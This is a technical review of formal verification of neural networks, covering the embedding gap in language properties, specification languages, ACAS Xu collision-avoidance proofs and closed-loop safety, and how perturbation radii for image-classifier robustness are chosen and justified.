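Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difference between a property stated in the problem's own terms and one stated over network inputs. Quantities in metres are easy to convert, because a formula maps them to network inputs and back. Discrete inputs are harder. A yes-or-no input, encoded as 1 or 0, usually enters a query as the whole range from 0 to 1, so a counterexample may have a value such as 0.4, which corresponds to neither yes nor no.

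The gap is much wider for language. The competition benchmark safeNLP has two small networks that screen messages to a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a vector, and the networks receive 30 numbers. To build a property, the benchmark's developers take one sentence from the class to be recognised, generate variants with typos, changed words and new phrasing, and draw the smallest box around all their vectors. The network must assign the right class to every point in the box. Ladner and colleagues report that two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 1,080 of these properties in 2026, proving 418 and refuting 662.

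These results show clearly how the networks behave, but not how the chatbot does. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, and nobody can convert it back into words to check. A proof is useful only if the box represents the sentences it is meant to represent.

This requires the variants to keep the meaning of the original. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", and one of its answers was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being a robot. If that sentence's vector is in the box, a proof that the network gives the whole box the original class also proves that it misclassifies this sentence.

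The box must also contain variants that nobody generated in advance, since users will write their own. A small ball around one sentence rarely contains such variants because, as *ANTONIO* (2023) points out, very few points in the space correspond to valid sentences. Casadio and colleagues found that smaller balls are easier to verify but capture fewer unseen sentences, and that boxes built from variants are easier to verify than balls and capture more unseen sentences.

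The box must exclude sentences with other meanings, which is difficult because its shape is crude. The smallest box around the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1) and (1, 0), which may belong to quite different sentences. The tightest convex shape would fit better, but in 30 dimensions the time to compute it grows with the 15th power of the number of points. Casadio and colleagues instead rotate the data so that the boxes fit more closely, and trim a box if a known sentence of the wrong class falls inside. Trimming may leave misspelled versions of that sentence in the box, and a network that classifies those correctly then cannot pass verification.

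Lastly, the chatbot must use the same Sentence-BERT model and reduction to 30 numbers as the benchmark. Both are outside the verified network, and changing either can move a sentence out of its box.

An assessor can have people review the variants and count how many new sentences of each class fall inside the boxes. But these checks rely on samples, so even with a perfect proof, the claim "the chatbot recognises rephrasings of this question" is only as strong as the sampling. A better specification language would not solve this. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to language and vision, which lack clearly defined criteria for correctness.

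### Choosing between the languages

| | Vehicle | DNNP | CAISAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | Short named definitions; the compiler checks tensor sizes | Familiar to Python users, but the meaning can depend on imported code | Named definitions in a typed language that few machine-learning engineers know |
| Quantifiers | "For all" and "there exists", but not one inside the other | "For all", over one network input | Both in the grammar, but no direct support for one inside the other |
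| Reasons to trust the translation | Proofs that compilation to queries is sound | Comparison of several verifiers | Comparison of several verifiers |
| Record of the run | Proof cache with parameter values and file hashes | Result and time for each verifier | Results collected from each tool |

Vehicle's soundness proofs, which Daggitt and colleagues wrote in Agda, are an advantage. They also cover the compiler's other output, a training objective that pushes a network towards the property, but not the export to theorem provers. The compiler itself is a separate program written in Haskell, so it could still contain coding errors. For an important claim, it would be sensible to write the property in both Vehicle and CAISAR and compare the answers.

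All three languages can express most of what ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires of a stability criterion. In the Vehicle example, the data set, `valid` and `near` define the domain, `Label` gives the possible outputs, and the last lines state the expected stability. The example omits the value of ε because the developer supplies it when running the tool, and the DNNP example omits it too. The assessor therefore needs the proof cache or the exact command as well as the specification. None of the languages requires the author to describe the domain through attributes of the environment, such as the scanner that produced the digits, so that description has to come from another document.

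## Collision-avoidance networks: ten proved or refuted properties and the closed loop

The ACAS Xu networks take distances, angles and speeds as inputs, so a specification can define their input domain in physical terms. Researchers have used these networks to test verifiers since 2017, and later work on whole encounters between aircraft makes it possible to compare a proof about a network with a proof that the aircraft stay apart.

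### The table and its replacement

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect impending collisions between aircraft and recommend manoeuvres. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers describe an encounter by its possible states, the probability of moving from one state to another under each advisory, and the penalties for collisions and needless alerts. They then use dynamic programming to compute a score for every advisory in every state on a grid.

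Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the resulting table takes up over 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware with limited memory. The 45 neural networks that approximate the table need less than 3 megabytes.

Seven quantities describe an encounter:

- ρ, the distance from the system's own aircraft (the ownship) to the other aircraft (the intruder)
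- θ, the angle to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- the speeds of the two aircraft
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The developers trained a separate network for each combination of previous advisory (five options) and τ (nine values), so each network takes only the five remaining inputs. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to the left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

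These networks are an early prototype, not the fielded system. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), ACAS X is now an international standard whose logic comes from dynamic programming, and its versions for unmanned aircraft advise climbs and descents as well as turns. The prototype networks advise only turns, so a result about them does not carry over to the standardised system.

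### Ten properties over boxes

Physical inputs make global properties easy to write. Property 3 covers head-on encounters at close range:

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, ψ ≥ 3.10 radians, ownship speed ≥ 980 feet per second, intruder speed ≥ 960 feet per second → "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

If the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship, the network must advise a turn. Each limit has its own unit, which a pilot or engineer can check.

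Katz, Barrett and colleagues also tested local robustness around five inputs. At one of them, the advisory could change within a radius of 0.05 but not within 0.025. Such a radius is harder to interpret because the same number applies to distance, angle and speed.

The table gives their results for all ten properties.

| | Requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 109.6 |
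| 2 | Same encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23.0 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Slower intruder close ahead and flying away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
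| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Refuted | 11.1 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The team ran 171 checks, of which 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a refutation and 5 in a timeout. The finished checks took about ten days of computing.

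Properties 1 and 2 are weaker than they look. A network could satisfy property 1 and still advise a strong left turn away from a distant, slow intruder, for example by giving "clear of conflict" a score of 1,400 and "strong left" a score of 100.

The two refuted properties led to opposite conclusions. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault, since the network's advisory was inconsistent with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the team accepted the networks' behaviour. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample shows only that a network lacks a property, and someone still has to decide whether the network or the property needs to change.

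### How Reluplex works

Katz, Barrett and colleagues built the verifier Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. The initial values may violate the ReLU relation between input and output or the limits on a variable, and the algorithm repairs these violations one at a time. After repairing the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases according to the sign of that ReLU's input.

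The repairs greatly reduce the amount of splitting. After splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the algorithm could often use the tighter limits to settle all the others. In a comparison on eight simple properties, with four hours for each, Reluplex solved all eight, and the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic and corrects the rounding error that builds up from time to time. Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness, so an assessor should treat the 130 proofs as very strong evidence but not as certain.

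### The present benchmark

The verification competition still uses the ten properties. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark of 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds, which they chose to keep the total under six hours. By comparison, Reluplex took 50 hours on property 6. Better algorithms explain only part of the shorter times, since the competition's hardware is also faster and can include graphics processors.

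The benchmark has 15 more instances than the 2017 study because it applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, whereas Katz, Barrett and colleagues left some out. For example, they did not test property 3 on the three networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and a τ of 60 seconds or more, presumably because an intruder straight ahead is no threat if it will stay well above or below the ownship for another minute. A refuted instance in the benchmark therefore does not necessarily indicate a fault in the network.

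### What a single advisory leaves out

The aircraft in property 3 approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so even from 1,800 feet apart they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship only about 22 feet sideways. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. So if they are at the same altitude, every encounter in the box ends in a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises. The proof of property 3 correctly shows that the network advises a turn, but it doesn't show that the turn helps.

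A well-timed turn protects the aircraft only if later advisories are consistent with it. The network issues a new advisory every second, and each one changes the position and heading that determine the next. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes the ten properties as "sanity checks" that do not guarantee safety over time. Guaranteeing safety over time requires analyzing the closed loop, meaning the network together with the motion of both aircraft.

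One approach is to turn safety over time into conditions on a single advisory. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) worked out where each advisory is safe and used Reluplex to check whether networks ever issued it elsewhere. They found thousands of unsafe advisories. But these networks were trained on a notional policy, so the counterexamples are not evidence about the prototype.

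### Proofs for two simplified systems

Julian and Kochenderfer instead tracked whole encounters. Parts of ACAS X were not public, so they built two notional systems inspired by early versions of it. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns.

Their method divides the possible states into small cells and uses the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory the network could issue in each cell. For each advisory, they compute the region the aircraft could reach one second later and mark every cell it touches. They then repeat the process from the marked cells. If the set of marked cells stops changing and contains no near mid-air collision, the aircraft are safe for an unlimited time.

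VerticalCAS has nine networks. For an intruder in level flight, the analysis proved that the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation, well above the 100-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. It used 653,600 cells and took 5.5 hours of processor time. The proof still held when the pilot's acceleration could differ from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, although the guaranteed separation fell to 101 feet. It failed at 6 feet per second squared.

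The proof also failed when the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond. If the system advises a descent while the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb, the ownship may pass through the intruder's altitude. This can cause the network to reverse its advice, and the sequence can repeat. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by adding a rule that blocks a second reversal.

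**HorizontalCAS** has 40 networks and fixes the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. The analysis used 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, and proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart. To get bounds this tight, Julian and Kochenderfer used networks that take the intruder's position as *x* and *y* coordinates instead of a distance and an angle.

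This proof assumes that the ownship turns at exactly the expected rate and flies straight when clear of conflict, and that the intruder never turns. The model behind the HorizontalCAS table allows the intruder to turn at up to 1 degree per second and the ownship at up to 1.5 when clear of conflict, so the proof covers fewer encounters than the system was designed for. Relaxing the turn rates even slightly made the proof fail, although retrained networks that alert more often could tolerate 0.2 degrees per second. The proof also failed with position errors of up to 5%.

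These failures do not show that the aircraft can collide, because the method treats any advisory possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it.

### Collisions in the prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 prototype networks themselves. Their aircraft model favours the system by assuming perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory immediately and exactly, constant speeds for both aircraft, and an intruder that flies straight. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range. The ownship flies at between 100 and 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at between 0 and 1,200.

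Such assumptions weaken a proof, because real pilots hesitate and real intruders turn. But a counterexample found under these ideal conditions is stronger evidence, because neither the pilot nor the sensors could have caused the failure.

Bak and Tran round the state of the encounter before it reaches the network, initially to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so they can run it on each one instead of reasoning about its layers. They work backwards from the collisions, which they divide into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and keep only the states in which the network would have issued the required advisory. They repeat this until no states are left, which proves the collisions in that group impossible, or until they reach a valid starting state,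 which gives a path to a collision.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters without rounding, and the original networks also failed. In one case the ownship was slow, and the turn came too late even though the system commanded it as soon as the intruder came into range. In a more worrying case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned the ownship back into it.

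A third collision took 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right as the angle θ jumped from −π to π. Both values mean that the intruder is directly behind, but they are opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause of the collision. Checking a local robustness property would probably not reveal the switch, because a small ball around −π does not contain π.

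Random simulations rarely found such cases. A batch of 1.5 million simulations contained an average of 17 collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes. The fastest ownship in any simulated collision flew at 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964. Developers often judge these systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without the system, but a good result can hide collisions that the system itself causes.

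Bak and Tran also proved safety for a smaller domain, in which the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Using finer rounding, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and ruled out every collision in their model. But the proof covers the networks with the rounding step, so it applies to an aircraft only if the aircraft rounds its inputs the same way. The model also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time.

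At the speeds used for HorizontalCAS, 200 and 185 feet per second, the rounded prototype was also proved safe, in about a minute on a 128-processor machine. The same networks can therefore be safe over one range of speeds and allow collisions over another.

A closed-loop result also depends on details that do not affect a property of a single network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues list 40 seconds as the sixth value of τ, while Bak and Tran list 50. One of these is probably a misprint, and an analyst needs the correct value to determine which network is active at each moment.

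### Stability and reachability

Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 are stability properties in the ISO/IEC sense because each specifies a single advisory for a whole box. Properties 3 and 4 don't qualify because they only exclude "clear of conflict", so a network could satisfy them while alternating between strong left and strong right within the box.

The closed-loop results concern reachability, meaning whether the system can reach a near mid-air collision. Julian and Kochenderfer also searched for initial states from which HorizontalCAS is safe. They proved it safe if it starts acting while the ownship could still fly straight for 24 seconds without coming within 2,000 feet of the intruder, but the proof failed when that time was 20 seconds.

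### What closed-loop tools can solve in 2026

The best public measure of general-purpose tools is ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 closed-loop benchmarks. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. They receive the state of the system directly, so the benchmarks avoid the extra difficulty of camera input.

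One of the benchmarks is a much smaller version of the VerticalCAS problem that Julian and Kochenderfer studied. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, the ownship has one of four vertical speeds, and the encounter lasts ten seconds. Three tools were run on it and finished every case in under 0.4 seconds. The system was safe for two of the four speeds when the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, and for one when the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer together.

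These results do not prove the full requirement, which covers every sequence of permitted accelerations. Choosing the worst acceleration at each step need not produce the worst encounter, because an acceleration that brings the aircraft closer now may lead to better advice a second later. The written benchmark also gives the climb and descend advisories in the wrong units, as 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound, instead of the 1,500 feet per minute in Julian and Kochenderfer.

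Tools can verify larger problems, but doing so can take a lot of computation. For a small drone with 12 state variables, CORA proved in 33 seconds that the drone reaches its target altitude and stays there. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and divided the initial states into 1,024 parts, while JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the range of each varying initial state to a hundredth of its size. No tool could prove that a docking spacecraft obeys its speed limit over the full set of initial states, even though its controller has only two hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the limit being a nonlinear function of the spacecraft's position and speed.

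The tools also gave opposite results for a controller that balances a pendulum. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the controller meets its requirement when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that acts continuously, and the same controller fails the requirement under that assumption.

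## How large a perturbation? Choosing the radius for image classifiers

The ACAS Xu properties have limits in feet and radians. A robustness property for an image classifier instead has a perturbation radius ε, which limits the change in brightness. Researchers usually rescale brightness so that black is 0 and white is 1. One step of an 8-bit image is then 1/255, so a radius of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to eight steps.

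Many papers use a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.3 (about 77/255) for MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 grey images of handwritten digits. A proof at either radius has little bearing on a product unless someone can explain why the product's images would vary by that amount.

### Where 8/255 and 0.3 came from

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave reasons for some of the earliest radii. An 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. For MNIST they used 0.25, because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper and people can still read the altered digits. They also used 0.1 on CIFAR-10, without giving a reason, but they had already rescaled those images in another way, so the figure isn't comparable with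 8/255.

The radii that became standard are those of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images that an attack finds within the radius. They wrote that the permitted changes should capture perceptual similarity, but they gave no argument in the main text for 0.3 on MNIST or 8 steps on CIFAR-10. They also noted that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image a uniform grey, which makes robust classification impossible.

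The choice of 0.3 may partly reflect the radii at which networks could be trained. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining the MNIST network at radii from 0.1 to 1.0 failed at every radius above 0.3. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that ordinary adversarial training breaks down at a radius of about 0.35.

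Later researchers mostly adopted these choices. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, looked at 27 highly cited papers that measured attacks by pixel distance. About half used such distances because other papers did, a fifth assumed without evidence that they match human perception, and the rest offered no justification. More recently, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) describes the radii in its field as chosen arbitrarily for each data set, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still takes some of its radii from the ranges common in earlier verification work.

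### Radii that serve a competition

Unlike product developers, benchmark designers need problems that separate good verifiers from bad ones. Kaulen and colleagues describe how benchmark designers approached this for the 2025 verification competition.

One benchmark contains two vision transformers, image classifiers with the same kind of architecture as large language models, and uses a radius of 1/255 on CIFAR-10. The designers first attacked each image with projected gradient descent, which changes the image in small steps towards a wrong answer while staying inside the ball. They tried 1,000 starting points per image and dropped every image on which the attack succeeded. They also dropped every image that a basic verification method could easily prove robust, then picked 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

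Because of this filter, the results cannot be used to measure how robust the networks are. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test images, the attack succeeds on 300 and the basic method proves robustness on 600. A verifier that proves 40 of the remaining 100 scores 40% on the benchmark, although the network is robust on at least 64% of the test images. With other numbers, the score could overstate the network's robustness. A CIFAR-100 benchmark also left out the easy proofs, but it kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the instances, to catch unsound tools.

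For traffic signs, the designers tried radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in brightness steps, on three images for each of three networks. The resulting 45 properties, at 480 seconds each, exactly fill the competition's six-hour limit. Three images per network are far too few to represent the signs along a road, whatever the radius.

The power-grid benchmark goes furthest in fitting the radius to the network. Its designers adjusted both the perturbation size and the permitted violation by checking whether projected gradient descent could easily find a counterexample, so the network resists that attack by construction. They acknowledge that the perturbation does not exactly match physical laws.

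All of this is reasonable in a competition, but the developer of a product would have to derive the radius from something outside the network, fix it before seeing the results, and apply it to images representative of those the product will receive. Otherwise a weak network can pass because the radius was small.

### Sensor noise

A developer first has to decide what the perturbation ball represents. The German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2, cited in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), separates robustness against deliberate attacks from robustness against data corruption. If the concern is an attacker, the radius should reflect what the attacker can do, and small pixel changes are often a poor guide to that. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) finds the usual small-perturbation rules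 hard to connect with realistic attacks. For example, a sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the altered image lies outside a ball of radius 8/255 around the original.

If the concern is corruption, the developer can measure it. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) proposes treating the radius as a contract between two teams. One team proves that the network tolerates input errors up to ε, and the other builds sensors whose errors stay below ε. This is probably the cleanest justification for a radius, because an assessor can check each team's claim separately.

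The radius has to account for all the values in an image together. Suppose a camera adds independent, normally distributed noise to each value, with a standard deviation of 2 steps. Any single value stays within three standard deviations, or 6 steps, 99.7% of the time. But a 32-by-32 colour photograph has 3,072 values, and typically about eight of them will move by more than 6 steps. Only about one noisy photograph in 4,000 lies inside a ball of that radius. To contain 99% of them, the radius has to be about 9.3 steps, which is more than 8/255.

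A ball of that size also contains patterns far more harmful than random noise. If a score adds up all 3,072 values with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative, random noise largely cancels out and typically shifts the score by about 2 × √3072, or 111 times the size of one weight. The worst pattern in the ball changes every value by 9.3 in the harmful direction and shifts the score by 9.3 × 3072, or about 28,600 times the size of one weight, more than 250 times the typical shift from noise. A proof of robustness at this radius is therefore more than sufficient for noise, but a counterexample is not evidence that noise will ever cause an error.

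### The distance between classes

Another approach is to find the largest radius that could make sense for a data set. If a cat photograph and a dog photograph differ by at most 0.2 in every pixel value, balls of radius 0.15 around them overlap, so no classifier can label every point in the first ball "cat" and every point in the second "dog".

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this distance for four data sets. They call a data set *r*-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2*r* apart. The last column below gives the largest such *r* for the training images, which is half the measured distance.

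| Data set | Usual radius, according to Yang and colleagues | Smallest L∞ distance between training images of different classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 (94/255) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 (23/255) |

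Yang and colleagues also proved that *r*-separated data always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust at radius *r*. The classifier gives each image the label of the nearest class. An image that moves by less than *r* is still within *r* of its own class and more than *r* from every other class, because the other classes started at least 2*r* away. Its label therefore stays correct. By this test, a radius of 8/255 is achievable on CIFAR-10, and 0.3 is achievable on MNIST, but 0.4 is not.

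The distances depend on how the data is cleaned. To get the figure for SVHN, the team removed three of 73,257 images, including a duplicate with more than one label. Adding more images can only shrink the smallest distance. Even a reliable figure can show only that a radius is too large for the data. It is not evidence that real disturbances reach 27/255, or that every image within 27/255 of a cat is still a cat.

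### What people notice

Many papers justify small radii by calling the changes imperceptible, but the evidence for this at 8/255 is mixed. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people each judged whether 50 bird photographs had been altered. They did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, but spotted most of the alterations at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered images side by side, rating the changes on a scale where 1 meant imperceptible and 2 meant perceptible but not annoying. Their average rating was below 2 for radii up to 8/255 and above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255.

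Recent papers have become more careful about calling perturbations invisible. Neither *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) nor *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, makes that claim, and both report the same learned measure of visual difference. In the 2026 paper, attacks at 8/255 scored 0.067 on average, about the same as cropping two pixels and resizing (0.074) and far more than saving the image as a high-quality JPEG (0.006). In *RAID*, the measure rose from 0.09 at 8/255 to 0.40 at 32/255.

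No single radius matches what people see, because the smallest change they notice depends on its area and position. Sen and colleagues asked people to increase a change until they could just notice it, and analysed the answers of the 42 who passed an attention check. On a picture of a cat, the median was 35 steps when the change filled an 8-by-12-pixel rectangle, but 12 when it filled a 101-by-101 square. When 288 red values changed, people noticed at 37 steps if the values were around the cat's eyes and at 62 if they were scattered.

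For most products, the relevant test is whether people would still give the perturbed image the same label, not whether they can see the perturbation. A good classifier should recognise a cat in an obviously grainy photograph, for example. Visibility matters if an attacker has to get an image past a human inspector.

### Rotation, brightness and camera movement

Instead of using pixel distances, developers can state the change to an image in physical terms, such as an angle or a length. Researchers call such changes semantic perturbations. ISO/IEC's example of rotating a car by up to 5 degrees is one.

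Pixel balls are poorly suited to geometric changes. Rotating a 28-by-28 digit by 5 degrees moves the middle of each edge by about 1.2 pixels. At a sharp stroke boundary, a shift of one pixel can turn black into white, a change of 1.0. A ball large enough to contain the rotated digit would then contain every possible image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) makes the same point about changes of camera viewpoint.

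The alternative is to make the angle the variable. The developer calculates how each pixel depends on the angle, bounds those values over the permitted range, and gives the bounds to the verifier. A brightness property works the same way, with one number that shifts every pixel together. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, on a classifier under development at Airbus. As expected, they found it considerably more vulnerable to noise, which can change every pixel separately, than to changes in brightness or contrast. Reporting only the noise result would therefore understate the network's robustness to changes in brightness, such as those caused by a passing cloud.

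An angle or a distance is much easier to justify than a pixel radius, since a mechanic can measure how far a camera mount moves. But proving anything at realistic values is difficult. In the competition benchmark MetaRoom, networks classify 20 kinds of indoor object while the camera moves forwards or backwards, or turns. Kaulen and colleagues give example radii of 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees.

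The distance is a hundredth of a millimetre, less than the width of a human hair. The images are 56 pixels wide, so if the camera's field of view is 60 degrees, the rotation shifts the image by about 1/4,000 of a pixel. Any robot's camera moves more than this, so these radii are best read as showing what tools could prove when the designers built the benchmark.

Part of the difficulty comes from how the benchmark represents camera movement. It gives each pixel a range, from the lowest to the highest value recorded as the camera moved, and the verifier lets each pixel vary independently within its range. The resulting box contains every image from the real movement, so a proof is valid, but it also contains many images that no movement could produce.

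The calculation also needs a model of the scene. MetaRoom uses a point cloud, a dense three-dimensional map of the room. If the map is wrong, or a person walks through the room, the images in the box are not the ones the camera would record. A proof about camera movement therefore depends on the map as well as the network.

### When the radius is too large

A robustness property is trivial if the radius is too small, and wrong if the radius is so large that the ball includes images that deserve a different label. Meng and colleagues mention both dangers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence for the danger of too large a radius.

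Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes that alter an image's true label but not the network's answer, the reverse of an ordinary attack. Their program started from an MNIST test image, searched the training images of other classes, and rotated and shifted them slightly to find the closest match. It then moved the test image towards that match as far as the radius allowed. The team made 100 such images for each radius. One team member also altered 50 test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit.

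Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. The team counted a change as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

| Radius on MNIST | Labels changed, automated method | Labels changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People had no trouble with the unmodified digits. All of them gave the same label to 98 of the 100 clean images.

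The team then tested a network that other researchers had certified at a radius of 0.4. For 87% of the MNIST test images, a proof guaranteed the correct label for every image in the ball. On the 100 automatically generated images at this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

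The proof correctly shows that the network keeps its answer throughout the ball, but the specification is wrong because it requires the network to classify an image as a 3 even after someone has turned it into a 5. A better verifier cannot fix this, and a more robust network makes it worse. In the team's experiments, networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the altered images.

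These results also show that the distance between classes is a weak test for a radius. On MNIST, it allows any radius up to 0.369, yet people relabelled about a fifth to a quarter of the altered images at 0.3. MNIST contains only neat, centred digits, so it lacks many drawings that people can read, including some that lie between its classes.

MNIST is an unusually simple data set, and 8/255 on colour photographs is a much smaller change, but the margin between 8/255 and a change that alters what people see is not enormous. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. They also cite an example in which 16/255 was enough to make a picture of a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, although a random change of the same size would not have altered what the picture appeared to show.

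### What a small radius is good for

A radius can have some use even if it doesn't represent anything in the world. A proof at 1/255 rules out a basic kind of numerical fragility. If two image decoders never differ by more than one step, the proof guarantees that switching between them cannot change the label on that image. This guarantee is modest, but it is relevant in practice because engineers do replace decoders.

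At small radii, a counterexample is more informative than a proof. Few people would defend a classifier that changes its prediction when each pixel value moves by one step, and the same counterexample refutes the property at every larger radius. A developer who finds many such counterexamples has learned something important about the network, even without a theory of how to choose the radius.

Small radii can also help to compare networks, as *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* suggests. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varies greatly with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The comparison therefore needs more than one trained copy of each network, because one design may beat another by luck when each is trained with a single seed. The ranking may also differ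 between 1/255 and 8/255, so it is safer to report several radii.

### Setting the radius by calculation

Recent proposals try to replace the conventional values with calculated ones. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* sets one radius for each data set from the success of an attack:

η(ε) = 1 − (accuracy under attack at radius ε) / (ordinary accuracy)

The developer picks a target for η and finds the radius that produces it. If a model is 90% accurate and the target is 0.5, the developer uses the radius at which attacks cut accuracy to 45%. This makes experiments on different data sets comparable in difficulty, but it can't support a claim about a product, because the radius again depends on how weak the model is, and a more fragile model would get a smaller one.

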